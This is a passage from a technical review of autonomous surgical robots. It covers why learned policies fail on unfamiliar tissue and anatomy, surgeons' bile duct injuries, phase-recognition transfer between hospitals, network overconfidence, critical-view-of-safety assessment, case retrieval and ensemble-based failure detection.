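The policies trained only on the phantom succeeded in 7 of 60 trials on normal tissue and 10 of 60 on abnormal tissue. All real tissue was unfamiliar to these policies, and the arrangement of the tubes made no visible difference to their results. Adding the videos to the training raised the totals to 32 and 24. The unusual anatomy reduced the success rate only once the policies could handle the appearance of real tissue. A laboratory could therefore miss the problem if it tests unusual anatomy with a policy that still fails on ordinary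 tissue.

The advantage GR00T-H had in the needle task also disappeared here. With phantom data alone, it made four successful cuts on normal tissue, and ACT made three.

The results combine two abnormalities that call for different responses. If the tubes have switched sides, the robot should place the scissors elsewhere, but if the dissection is unfinished, a surgeon would probably not cut yet. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the cut, so a policy that did not cut would have been scored as a failure.

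### Wrong depth, wrong place, wrong tube

The team watched the trials on tissue and described the common errors but did not count them. In the needle task, the policies trained only on phantoms often went to the wrong place or the wrong depth. In the cutting task, the scissors sometimes approached the wrong tube. All these errors were less frequent when the training included the videos.

The depth errors may occur because these policies used only one image from the endoscope and one from a wrist camera, without the second endoscope view that gives a surgeon stereo vision. A policy then has to infer distance from cues such as the apparent size of the needle or the shadow under the instrument. Wet liver reflects light differently from a practice pad, so a cue that worked on the pad could give the wrong distance on tissue.

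Small depth errors in the training recordings can make a learned policy fail. In simulator tests for the rabbit appendix study, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, a policy trained on recordings with a depth error of 2.7 mm lifted the tissue in three of 16 episodes. After the researchers halved the error by correcting for sensor delays, the policy lifted it in 13 of 16.

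The approach to the wrong tube is harder to explain, because the correct tube carried three clips. The policy may have learned where in the picture the target usually is. In most training examples, steering towards that place and steering towards the clips produce the same movement, so the two habits have much the same training loss. They produce different movements when the tubes switch sides. The team did not test which habit its policies had learned.

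### How surgeons cut the wrong duct

Surgeons also mistake one duct for another. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 major injuries from keyhole gallbladder removals. They attributed 97% to a visual illusion and 3% to poor technical skill. In the most common type, 61% of the cases, the surgeon deliberately cut the common bile duct (the main duct), mistaking it for the cystic duct.

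In these patients, scar-like tissue held the neck of the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the cystic duct behind it. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the common duct stood out and seemed to run straight into it, as the cystic duct normally does. Clearing away the surrounding tissue strengthened the illusion, because the duct then moved whenever the gallbladder moved. The surgeon clipped and cut the common duct, which looked like a typical cystic duct.

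The 97% depends partly on how Way and colleagues defined misperception. They counted any case in which the surgeon deliberately cut one duct believing it to be another, or injured a hidden duct while believing it to be a safe distance away, and this covers most ways of injuring a bile duct. But they also had videotapes of 22 of the operations, each by a different surgeon, and judged the handling of the instruments adequate in all of them. Dekker and Hugh (2008), in *Laparoscopic bile duct injury*, likewise note that experienced surgeons cause the injury. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury*, the other structure that surgeons most often mistake for the cystic duct is a right hepatic duct that takes an unusual course.

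In 75% of the 252 cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury. Surgeons had taken routine X-rays of the bile ducts in 60 of the operations, and 43 of these X-rays showed the injury, but the surgeons interpreted only nine of them correctly. When surgeons took the X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Way and colleagues attribute the missed injuries to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement already made. A surgeon who had cut the common duct and then found another duct usually called it an "accessory" duct and carried on.

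Like the surgeon, the robot erred by following a usual pattern in a case where it did not hold. But the robot's task was much easier. A person had already decided which tube to cut and marked it with clips, so the robot did not have to identify any anatomy. The two tubes were the cystic duct and the cystic artery, and a gallbladder removal requires cutting both anyway. None of the SurgVIL trials reproduced the illusion that injures patients, in which the correct tube is hidden and the wrong one looks like it.

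More training video would not necessarily help software locate a hidden bile duct, because the camera would still not show it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), Cosma, Molnar and colleagues reviewed 39 reports on software that recognises anatomy or checks safety during gallbladder removal. They stress that labelling visible structures is different from knowing the complete anatomy, and that studies often excluded or barely covered patients with severe inflammation, scarring or active bleeding. None of the studies showed a reduction in bile duct injuries. They conclude that the evidence does not support letting software authorise a cut.

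### Losing track of the operation

A robot can also misjudge how far the operation has progressed. The policy in the rabbit study used only the last 0.2 seconds of input, too little to show whether the robot had already lifted the appendix. The researchers therefore added a separate network, the phase predictor, which estimated the current phase from recent endoscope images and gave it to the policy as an extra input. The four phases were approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, and cutting.

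On the test rig, with a rabbit cadaver, the predictor reached the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds and stayed there. From then on, the policy's input indicated that it was time to cut, regardless of what the instruments had done. The researchers found that the images from the rig lay outside the range of the predictor's training data.

Because the phases always come in the same order, the researchers allowed the predictor's output to move forwards but never back, which made the problem worse. This rule removes flicker between neighbouring phases on familiar images, but it makes every false step forward permanent on unfamiliar ones. If a predictor had a 1% chance of a false advance at each reading and took five readings a second, half of all runs would contain a false advance within about 14 seconds.

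Simulator tests show how much a wrong phase can worsen the policy's performance. When given the correct phase, the policy lifted the tissue, reached the site and closed its jaws there in 13 of 16 episodes. When a predictor trained on the demonstration videos supplied the phase, the policy succeeded in only 4 of 16, and the episodes in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 3 to 8. A predictor trained on the simulator's own images raised the number of successes only to 6.

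For the live rabbits, the surgeon therefore supplied the phase by pressing a key. The predictor kept running, and its estimate agreed with the surgeon's on 24.6% of control steps, close to the roughly 25% expected from choosing one of the four phases at random. Because the surgeon's input protected the policy from these errors, the three completed operations are evidence about its movements but not evidence that it can follow the operation by itself.

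### Phase recognition in a new hospital

The rabbit researchers point out that phase recognition has similar trouble when a system is moved to a new hospital. Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues studied this in *Inter-hospital transferability of AI* (2025), using 104 public videos of gallbladder removals from three centres and 21 videos from their own hospital. Their system used one network to process each image and another to follow the sequence over time. When trained on the hospital's own videos, it identified the phase of the operation correctly about 79.7% of the time. When trained only on the public videos, it did significantly worse at that hospital, despite having far more operations to learn from. Training on both sets gave the best result.

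Some models transfer better than this. In *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, researchers repeatedly trained a model on all but one source of videos and tested it on the source left out. Accuracy was 79%, 84%, 89% and 87% at four hospitals and 87% on Cholec80. With all sources in the training, accuracy was 89%, and surgeons who labelled the same videos agreed with each other 90% of the time. A varied training set can therefore limit the loss, although accuracy at one hospital was still ten points lower than with all sources included. *CPKD* (2025), which covers an operation to remove early tumours from the lining of the digestive tract, also reports lower accuracy on 95 videos from two outside centres. The researchers attribute this to differences in instruments and operator experience.

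These percentages can hide the errors that matter most for a robot. Accuracy here is the share of video time labelled correctly, and the phases vary greatly in length. If clipping and cutting took up 5% of a video, a network could miss that phase completely and still score 95%.

### Why the network's confidence gives no warning

A phase recogniser would be safer if it reported low confidence in an unfamiliar hospital. The usual design gives no such assurance. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each phase $i$ and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

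$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one and there is no output for "none of these", so every image gets a most likely phase, even a black image or a picture of the ceiling. *Surgical Phase Recognition*, a study comparing public datasets with videos from a medical centre, notes that real operations may contain phases missing from the public data. A network with seven outputs has to label such a phase as one of those seven.

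The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores. With two phases, scores of 9 and 5 give the first phase a probability of 98%, and so do scores of −5 and −9. An image that matches neither phase well can therefore produce the same confidence as one that clearly matches the first. The probability reflects how much higher the network scores one phase than the others, not whether it has trained on anything similar.

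Far from the training data, the problem gets worse. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Within any region of inputs where the same units are active, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $t$, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point on, the difference between the scores of phases $i$ and $j$ is

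$$z_i - z_j = t\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j)$$

where $v_i$, $v_j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are fixed numbers for that region. Unless $(v_i - v_j)\cdot x$ happens to be zero, the difference keeps growing with $t$. If it equals $0.5t$, for example, the network's confidence is 62% at $t = 1$, 99.3% at $t = 10$ and 99.995% at $t = 20$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such classifiers almost always become highly confident far from their training data.

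The proof does not apply directly to endoscope images. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, pixel values have a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. A real network may well be less confident on some unfamiliar images, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, because the loss measures only how correct the network's answers are on the training images.

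Researchers have tried to make networks less confident on inputs far from their training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on artificial inputs of this kind, which worked well without increasing the error on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes an extra class whose probability is guaranteed to exceed the others as an input moves away from the training data. Both methods might catch a badly corrupted image. A gallbladder whose artery and duct have switched sides is harder to catch, because the colours, organs and instruments are all familiar and the image may lie close to thousands in the training set.

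Many movement policies do not give even a probability. ACT attaches none to its movements, and the rabbit study's predictor returned only a phase and two timing estimates. When the predictor settled on the cutting phase after 10.6 seconds, its output had the same form as a correct one.

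## How a surgical situation is encoded and matched with earlier cases

The phase predictor in the rabbit study reduced each endoscope image to one of four labels. Software can describe the same scene in more detail. With a good enough description, it could search recordings of earlier operations for similar moments and find what the surgeons did next. If the search found nothing similar, that could serve as a warning that the situation is novel. Both the search and the warning depend on which details the description keeps.

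### One moment in five forms

Suppose a grasper is pulling the neck of the gallbladder aside while the jaws of a clip applier close around the cystic duct. Some fat still lies behind the duct. The table shows this moment in five forms.

| Form | The moment in this form |
|---|---|
| Phase label | Clipping and cutting |
| Action triplets | (grasper, retract, gallbladder) and (clipper, clip, cystic duct) |
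| Ontology entry | An activity of the type "clipping", with a clip applier as its instrument, the cystic duct as its target, a start time and an end time, belonging to the clipping phase |
| Scene graph | Objects: gallbladder, duct, grasper, clip applier, fat. Relations: the grasper holds the gallbladder, the clip applier surrounds the duct, the duct enters the gallbladder, the fat lies behind the duct |
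| Embedding | Several hundred numbers, beginning for example 0.12, −0.40, 0.07 |

The phase label is enough to predict roughly which instruments the surgeon will need, but it stays the same for minutes. It doesn't record the fat, and it would be "clipping and cutting" before the first clip, after the last cut, and with the clip applier around the wrong duct.

An action triplet consists of an instrument, a verb and a target. The usual dataset is CholecT50, which contains 50 videos of gallbladder removals and, according to *TrajPred* (2026), about 100,900 labelled frames, one per second. Its six instruments, ten verbs and 15 targets could form 900 combinations. *Why Deep Surgical Models Fail?* (2022) explains that researchers use only 100, chosen for surgical relevance, because many of the others make no sense. The smaller set keeps the task manageable, but some dangerous actions have no triplet.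 For example, the common bile duct isn't one of the 15 targets, so a clip on it would have to be labelled as something else.

A triplet also leaves out how well the surgeon performed the action. A clip placed near the gallbladder gets the same triplet as one placed dangerously low on the duct. Plain triplets don't record which of two graspers is performing which action, although *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets* (2026) describes newer methods that attach each triplet to a box or outline around one instrument.

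The target is the hardest part for software to recognise. *Surg-R1* (2026) reports results for a general vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and produces text) fine-tuned on CholecT50. The model's mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a model ranks images that contain something above those that don't, was 42% for instruments, 29% for verbs, 15% for targets and 6% for complete triplets. Several general models without this fine-tuning scored about 2% for complete triplets. Networks designed for the task do considerably better. Identifying the target is what a robot needs most, because a scissor movement that is right on one tube can be disastrous on another.

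An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them, so that software can make inferences from an entry. For example, software could use one rule to infer from the clipping entry in the table that the phase is clipping and cutting, and another to flag any cut on a tube with fewer than three clips. A shared ontology also lets hospitals pool their records even if they use different words for the same instrument.

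The main example in surgery is OntoSPM, an ontology of surgical process models. *Toward a standard ontology of surgical process models* describes how European research groups agreed in 2016 that the field needed a shared ontology, because earlier efforts had mostly stayed within single groups. The OntoSPM project also aims to label surgical videos and recordings of instrument movements with terms from the ontology. BioPortal's *Ontology Surgical Process Model* (2026) lists a version from July 2026 that can represent an operation at several levels of detail. However, an entry can record only what the vocabulary has terms for, and a person or another program must first recognise the clip applier and the duct. If that recognition is wrong, applying the rules will produce wrong conclusions.

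A scene graph keeps more of the spatial arrangement. It represents objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Xu, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment*, write the graph for one image as

$$G = (V, E), \qquad v_j = (l_j, \sigma_j, m_j), \qquad e_{jk} = r(v_j, v_k)$$

where $l_j$ is the name of object $j$, $\sigma_j$ is the software's confidence that it has found the object, $m_j$ is the object's outline in the image, and $r(v_j, v_k)$ is the spatial relation between objects $j$ and $k$. To build the graph, a segmentation network first outlines each organ and instrument. Anything it misses has no node, and *CasCVS-Net* (2026) notes that the small structures that matter most for safety are among the hardest to locate.

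An embedding requires nobody to decide in advance which objects matter. SurgVLP, introduced in *Learning Multi-modal Representations by Watching Hundreds of Surgical Video Lectures* (2023), learned from clips of video lectures and transcripts of what the lecturers were saying. One network embeds the clip and another embeds the text. Training makes the similarity $s_{ii}$ between a clip and its own text high, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ to other texts low. A common form of the loss for $N$ pairs is

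$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. After training, the software can name the phase of a new clip without any labelled examples. As *Can LLM-Generated Text Empower Surgical Vision-Language Pre-training?* (2026) describes, it embeds a written description of each phase and picks the one most similar to the clip.

Surgical embeddings have improved, though unevenly. *SurgNarrator* (2026) compares how well several models recognise instruments without labelled examples. Averaged over three datasets, CLIP, a general model for photographs, scored 25% mAP, SurgVLP 30% and its successor PeskaVLP 38%. On the dataset of prostate operations, SurgVLP scored only one point more than CLIP. *HyperVLP* (2026) places embeddings in a curved space to preserve the hierarchy of phases and steps, with distance from the centre reflecting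 how general a description is. In its own tests on four datasets, it classified phases better than the earlier models.

Nobody can tell from an embedding whether it includes the fat behind the duct. The training gives little weight to details that lecturers rarely mention, and fine detail can also disappear before encoding, when images are shrunk. The tests in *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. This would reduce a duct 40 pixels across in a picture 1,920 pixels wide to less than five pixels.

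### A situation defined by what makes it safe

The critical view of safety describes a situation by what a surgeon must establish before doing something irreversible. It has three criteria: the surgeon has cleared the triangle beside the liver of fat and fibrous tissue, has detached the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. In the example, the fat behind the duct would probably mean that the first criterion isn't met, even though the phase label and the triplets are correct.

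Applying the criteria is difficult for people too. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by an American surgical society with 1,000 videos from 24 countries, each covering the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip. To qualify as raters, candidates had to match expert ratings at least 75% of the time in an exam, and only 27 of 67 passed. Three raters judged each video, and a majority found the triangle clear in 600 videos, two structures visible in 413, and the lower third detached in 395. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports that all three criteria were met in only 267.

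Thirteen teams submitted models. The best average score was 69.1% mAP, ten points above the organisers' baseline, an existing method. The top scores on the individual criteria were 85.3% for the cleared triangle, 66.0% for the detached lower third and 59.1% for the two structures. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because a model that ranks frames at random scores about the share of frames that meet the criterion, and the triangle was clear most often. But the models did better on the lower third than on the two structures, even though it was met slightly less often, so the two-structures criterion seems harder for them. It is also the criterion most directly tied to mistaking one duct for another.

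Xu and colleagues represented each scene in Endoscapes, a smaller public dataset, as a graph and compared it with a reference graph of safe anatomy. Separate checks tested each part, and a language model combined the results. The system scored 68.1% mAP, compared with 51.4% for SurgVLP's image network, which was pretrained on surgical lectures, and 51.5% for an ordinary image network without surgical pretraining. Removing the graph and everything built on it reduced the system's score to 43.6%. On this dataset, pretraining on surgical lectures made no difference, but representing the anatomy explicitly appeared to help a lot.

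General vision-language models do much worse. *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on half of the same test images in February 2026. When prompted directly, the models scored between 27.9% and 30.9%. The researchers then worked with surgeons to split each criterion into yes-or-no checks with fixed weights, and the best model reached 37.0%. Newer models may do better.

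One published example shows a weakness of adding up weighted checks. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no to both checks on whether the triangle was free of fat and fibrous tissue. It answered yes to four others, three of which were about whether the picture was good enough to judge. Those four had a combined weight of 0.6, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the triangle counted as cleared. The result was correct according to the expert label, but a triangle that really was full of fat could pass the same way.

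A robot would need a decision rather than a ranking. Xiang and colleagues tested software that had to decide whether a video showed the critical view, using a threshold meant to limit wrong confirmations to 10% of the videos that lacked it. In the 300 test videos, the software wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 that lacked it, close to the target. But it wrongly confirmed 8 (21%) of the 39 videos in which one of the three raters had thought all the criteria were met.

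Errors collect there because software that reproduces expert opinion well gives a video a higher score if some raters would accept it, even when the panel rejects it. For example, if eight of the society's 20 raters would accept a video, a panel of three drawn at random from the 20 would still reject it about two times in three. Yet the video is more likely to pass the software's threshold than one that nobody would accept. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, more accurate software of the same kind confirms at least as many disputed videos at a fixed overall error rate. Their test results don't settle whether this happens in practice, because the less accurate of their two models confirmed more disputed videos (12 of 39).

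With a stricter threshold designed to protect disputed videos, the main model wrongly confirmed only two of the 39, but the share of adequate videos that it confirmed at the right time fell from 35% to 10%. About half the confirmations were wrong under both thresholds. Xiang and colleagues intend the software only as a second opinion for a surgeon who checks the anatomy anyway. Under the ordinary threshold, a robot that treated each confirmation as permission to clip would have clipped without an adequate view in 25 of 54 cases.

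### Retrieving a similar case

To search earlier operations, the software first embeds every stored clip and saves it with a record of what the surgeon did next and how that turned out. It then embeds the current clip in the same way and ranks the stored clips by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

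Suppose that the embeddings have only three numbers. The current clip is $x = (2, 1, 2)$ and the stored clips are $A = (2, 2, 1)$ and $B = (-1, 2, 2)$. Each has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. The similarities are then

$$\cos(x, A) = \frac{4 + 2 + 2}{9} \approx 0.89, \qquad \cos(x, B) = \frac{-2 + 2 + 4}{9} \approx 0.44$$

so $A$ ranks first. If the surgeon closed the clip in case $A$ but cleared away more fat first in case $B$, the software would suggest closing the clip.

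This approach, called case-based reasoning, is much older than surgical embeddings. In 1994 Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it as a cycle of four steps. The system retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises the solution if it doesn't work, and retains the new experience. People can inspect the retrieved case, which is an advantage over a policy that encodes its demonstrations in a neural network's weights. A surgeon who sees that the tubes in the retrieved case are arranged differently from the current patient's can reject the case at once.

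The last three steps are hard to apply in surgery. The next patient's duct is in a different place, so the robot can't reuse the recorded movements directly, but it can reuse the decision, such as clipping the artery before the duct, and have a policy generate the movements. Revision normally means trying a solution and then repairing it. A cut can't be undone, so someone would have to check the solution beforehand.

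Retaining a case requires knowing how it ended. Surgeons often don't notice a bile duct injury while operating, as in most of Way and colleagues' cases. If the library recorded outcomes at the end of the operation, it would store operations with unnoticed injuries as successes, and the system would later recommend repeating them. Each record would have to stay open until the patient had recovered, perhaps for months.

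### What has run on a robot

Most surgical retrieval has been tested only on recorded video. SurgVLP, for example, could search for video clips using a typed sentence. *SurgNarrator*, which also uses retrieval to interpret surgical video, reports better results than earlier surgical models on most of 12 recognition tasks. These tests measure whether the software finds or names the right thing, not whether a surgeon or robot makes a better decision after seeing the retrieved case.

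Retrieval-augmented language models usually search text. The software embeds passages from guidelines or textbooks, finds those closest to a question, and adds them to the model's input. *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions SurgeryLLM as an attempt to support surgical decisions with medical text. Such a system could supply the guideline on bleeding, but another component would have to detect it during the operation.

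An experiment by You and colleagues gives some indication of how much the choice of cases matters. They gave each model four labelled example images along with the one it had to judge. Without the examples, GPT-4.1 mini's average score fell from 36.9% to 30.5%. Randomly chosen examples did not work well enough. The useful ones showed each condition clearly, and some were pairs with the same background that differed in only one criterion. The researchers picked them by hand from the same dataset and left unfamiliar cases, where a robot would most need help, to future work.

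Outside surgery, some robots act directly on retrieved demonstrations. In 2021, researchers at New York University built a policy called VINN that finds the stored images closest to the current one and outputs a weighted average of the movements recorded with them. A real robot used VINN to open doors. STRAP, from 2024, instead retrieves useful pieces of demonstrations from a large collection and trains a policy on them.

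Averaging the movements from retrieved demonstrations would be risky near two tubes. If half the demonstrations steer towards the left tube and half towards the right, the average movement leads between them. Retrieving a single case avoids this but makes the robot depend on one recording. SRT-H, GR00T-H and the rabbit policy don't look up earlier cases during an operation.

Zhou and colleagues come closer, with a robot that holds the camera for a surgeon. Their software first divides recorded operations into events of three kinds: an instrument working on tissue, a change in the camera's distance, and a loss of image quality from smoke or a dirty lens. It stores each event with its start and end times, a description of the scene and the way the camera moved in response. It then groups similar events into a small set of camera strategies. To decide which events belong together, it starts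 from a combined score

$$G_A = \mu S + (1 - \mu) A$$

where $S$ measures how similar two events are, $A$ records whether they are neighbours in time, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two.

During an operation, a vision-language model picks a strategy and a direction for each of the camera's six kinds of movement. A conventional controller decides how far to move and keeps the camera pivoting around the incision. On silicone models and ex vivo pig tissue, the robot kept the view centred with 35% less error than junior surgeons and reduced image shake by 62%. These are good results for reusing experience on a real robot, but the robot never searches for an individual case because the earlier operations have already been condensed into strategies. It can also usually correct a badly aimed camera by moving it back.

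Of the five forms, the phase label has guided a robot in live animals, though in the rabbit study a surgeon had to supply the label. Alapatt and colleagues cite earlier software for the critical view that gave surgeons feedback during operations but controlled no instruments.

### Distance to the nearest case

If similar cases are close together, the distance to the closest one might measure how novel the present situation is. With stored embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_n$, this distance is

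$$d(x) = 1 - \max_i \cos(x, c_i)$$

In the worked example, $d(x)$ is about 0.11, which suggests a familiar scene.

The ranking alone can't be used to detect an unfamiliar situation, because there is always a nearest case. Suppose the next video clip has the embedding $(2, -2, -1)$. Its similarity is −0.11 to $A$ and −0.89 to $B$, so it resembles neither, but $A$ still ranks first and the software suggests closing the surgical clip. The same problem affects phase recognition that matches video clips to descriptions, and tests can hide it. *A Hierarchy-Aware Video-Language Model Evaluation and Hyperbolic Baseline for Surgery* (2026) left the "other" category of a gastric bypass dataset out of its tests to allow a fair comparison with earlier work.

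Looking at the distance as well as the ranking would catch this example, but not a dangerous scene that resembles a safe one. Imagine an embedding of 768 numbers that are all the same size, some positive and some negative. If ten of them encode which tube is between the jaws, switching from the right tube to the wrong one reverses ten signs, and the similarity is still

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 10}{768} \approx 0.97$$

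If red dye on the tissue reverses 200 signs, the similarity falls to 0.48, so the harmless change looks far more novel than the dangerous one. Real embeddings don't separate information so neatly, but nothing in their training makes distance proportional to danger.

Data from Xiang and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem. They tested seven models on pairs of Endoscapes cases, one with an adequate view and one disputed. The models gave the adequate case the higher score 49% to 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The evidence is weak because there were only 20 disputed cases, and 18 of them came from the same unusually lenient rater. On the larger competition dataset, their main model ranked 69% of such pairs correctly.

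Refining the embedding cannot make distance from earlier cases reveal every novel situation. Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in how often different inputs occur, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Distance can detect this kind of change because the inputs look different. But it cannot detect a hidden duct that makes the usual action wrong while the image still looks familiar.

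Rare complications are hard to match because the library of earlier cases may hold few or no examples of them. *MEJO* (2025) counts the labels for the 100 triplets in CholecT45, a 45-video version of CholecT50. Three triplets have more than 10,000 labels each, while 84 have fewer than 1,000. Because the videos are labelled once a second, several hundred labels may come from only a few operations.

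If a complication occurs in one operation in 500, the chance that a library of 80 operations contains no example is $0.998^{80}$, or about 85%. A library of 1,000 operations would contain two examples on average, but would still have a 14% chance of containing none. Selecting which operations to include makes these gaps worse. Alapatt and colleagues excluded operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because of unsafe conditions, for example by switching to open surgery. A robot would most need to retrieve those cases when the right decision is to stop.

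### Thresholds, structure and events

The simplest solution is to set a threshold for $d(x)$, the distance to the nearest earlier case. If $d(x)$ exceeds the threshold, the software reports that it has no good match and doesn't suggest an action. Methods that bound the rate of false alarms can be used to choose the threshold. This detects scenes that are far from every earlier case, but not dangerous scenes that look like safe ones.

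A single threshold suits some parts of an operation better than others. Common steps have thousands of stored clips close together, while an uncommon but harmless step may have only a few that are far apart. The software could raise false alarms during the uncommon step and miss unusual situations during the common ones. Separate thresholds for each phase would help, as long as the phase label is right. Measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest case instead of the nearest would also prevent one strange recording from making a situation look familiar, though the ten cases should come from different operations.

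Structured descriptions can separate scenes that look alike. Before ranking stored cases, the software could exclude any that differ from the present one in the clip applier's target, the number of clips on the tube, or the state of any safety criterion. The search may then find no match, which is useful to know, whereas ranking alone always returns a case. It may also find no match because the software has mislabelled the target, an error current models often make. For a robot about to clip, stopping after such an error would usually be safer than acting on a misleading match.

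The critical view also lets a system assess safety without a similar earlier case. Xu and colleagues' system compares the anatomy with a definition of what is safe, so a third tube entering the gallbladder would violate the definition even if no stored operation contained one. Surgeons based the definition on decades of experience with injuries, and a robot can use that experience without a recording of each injury. However, few surgical situations have such a widely accepted definition.

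For rare complications, searching by event may work better than searching by appearance. If the library stores events with their times, as Zhou and colleagues' does, a query could retrieve every case in which bleeding began soon after a cut, along with what the surgeon did next. The cases could look quite different and come from different types of operation, so a few examples from each type might add up to a useful number. Zhou and colleagues' three kinds of event don't include bleeding, so someone would first have to define it as a new kind and label examples. An event search also depends on the complication causing a visible event during the operation. Blood appears within seconds of a cut, but a clip on the wrong duct may cause nothing visible before the operation ends.

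## Detecting trouble from the robot's own uncertainty

Policies like ACT don't output a confidence estimate with each movement, but engineers can estimate confidence by computing several answers to the same image and comparing them. If separately trained policies output nearly the same movement, the training data probably determines what to do in that situation, and if the movements differ widely, it probably doesn't. The method needs no recordings of failures, which are scarce in surgery. However, it only measures agreement, and answers that agree can still be wrong.

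### Missing data and unavoidable variation

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, and more data could reduce it. A policy trained only on gallbladders with two separable tubes should have high epistemic uncertainty when an artery crosses the duct. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that remains however many recordings a laboratory collects. For example, camera images contain noise, tissue slips out of a grasper in different ways, and one demonstrator may approach a needle from the left and another from above.

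A robot should stop when it has high epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. But aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation within the data, is present in every ordinary operation. A monitor that can't separate the two will raise alarms wherever the demonstrators performed the same step differently.

### Deep ensembles and dropout

To build a deep ensemble, researchers train the same network design $N$ times on the same demonstrations, each time starting from different random values of $\theta$. Near the training data, all $N$ networks have to produce about the same movement, because the loss penalises anything else. Far from the data, the loss does not constrain the output, so it depends partly on the random start and tends to differ between networks.

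During a rollout, every network receives the same image and proposes a movement $p_i$. The robot usually carries out the average, $\hat p$, and the variance measures the disagreement:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_i - \hat p \rVert^2$$

Suppose five networks propose moving the gripper 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 mm to the left. The average is 10 mm and the variance is 0.4 mm². On unfamiliar tissue, the proposals might be 10, 2, 18, −4 and 14 mm. The average of 8 mm still looks reasonable, but the variance is 64 mm², and one network proposes moving the gripper to the right.

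Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same image through the network $T$ times. Different units are off each time, so the outputs $\hat y_t$ vary around their average $\bar y$, and the variance is

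$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t - \bar y)^2$$

This saves the cost of training and storing several networks, although each estimate still takes many passes.

### Pulling tissue into shape

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on a dVRK that had to pull tissue into a desired shape. The policy, DeformerNet, takes the tissue's current shape, the desired shape and the point where the gripper holds the tissue, and computes how the gripper should move and turn. The team trained five copies on 11,566 examples, all of a simulated soft box, and used them on ex vivo chicken and beef without further training.

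The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials on chicken when the tasks were like those in its training. The dropout version, which used 100 passes per estimate, failed in all ten of its trials, so the team used only the ensemble in the remaining experiments. Thompson and colleagues conclude that ensembles give the stronger warning signal, but these robot trials mainly show that dropout spoiled the movements. In principle, a robot could move with dropout switched off and use the extra passes only for the warning, but the team does not report testing this.

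The ensemble succeeded in one of 15 harder trials, which involved a poorly chosen grasping point, an unfamiliar tissue shape or a target that required several movements in sequence, such as a fold.

The obvious alarm, one that goes off when the variance is high, did not work. In 30 trials on chicken, the variance was not clearly higher in failures than in successes. The change in variance after the first movement was much more useful:

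$$u = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_0)$$

The disagreement fell more sharply in successful trials than in failed ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between successes and failures, which would be zero if their distributions were identical, was 0.36 for the raw position variance and 3.1 for the change in variance from its starting value. Subtracting the starting value may help because all real tissue differs from a simulated box, which could raise the variance in both successful and failed trials.

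The team calculated one variance for the proposed positions and another for the proposed rotations. They set thresholds using those 30 trials, then ran 20 more on chicken and 20 on beef. If variance fell by too little, the robot asked for help and a person steered it through the rest of the task.

| Alarm based on | Chicken: failures flagged | Chicken: false alarms | Beef: failures flagged | Beef: false alarms |
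|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 10 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Rotation | 9 of 11 | 5 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Either | 10 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

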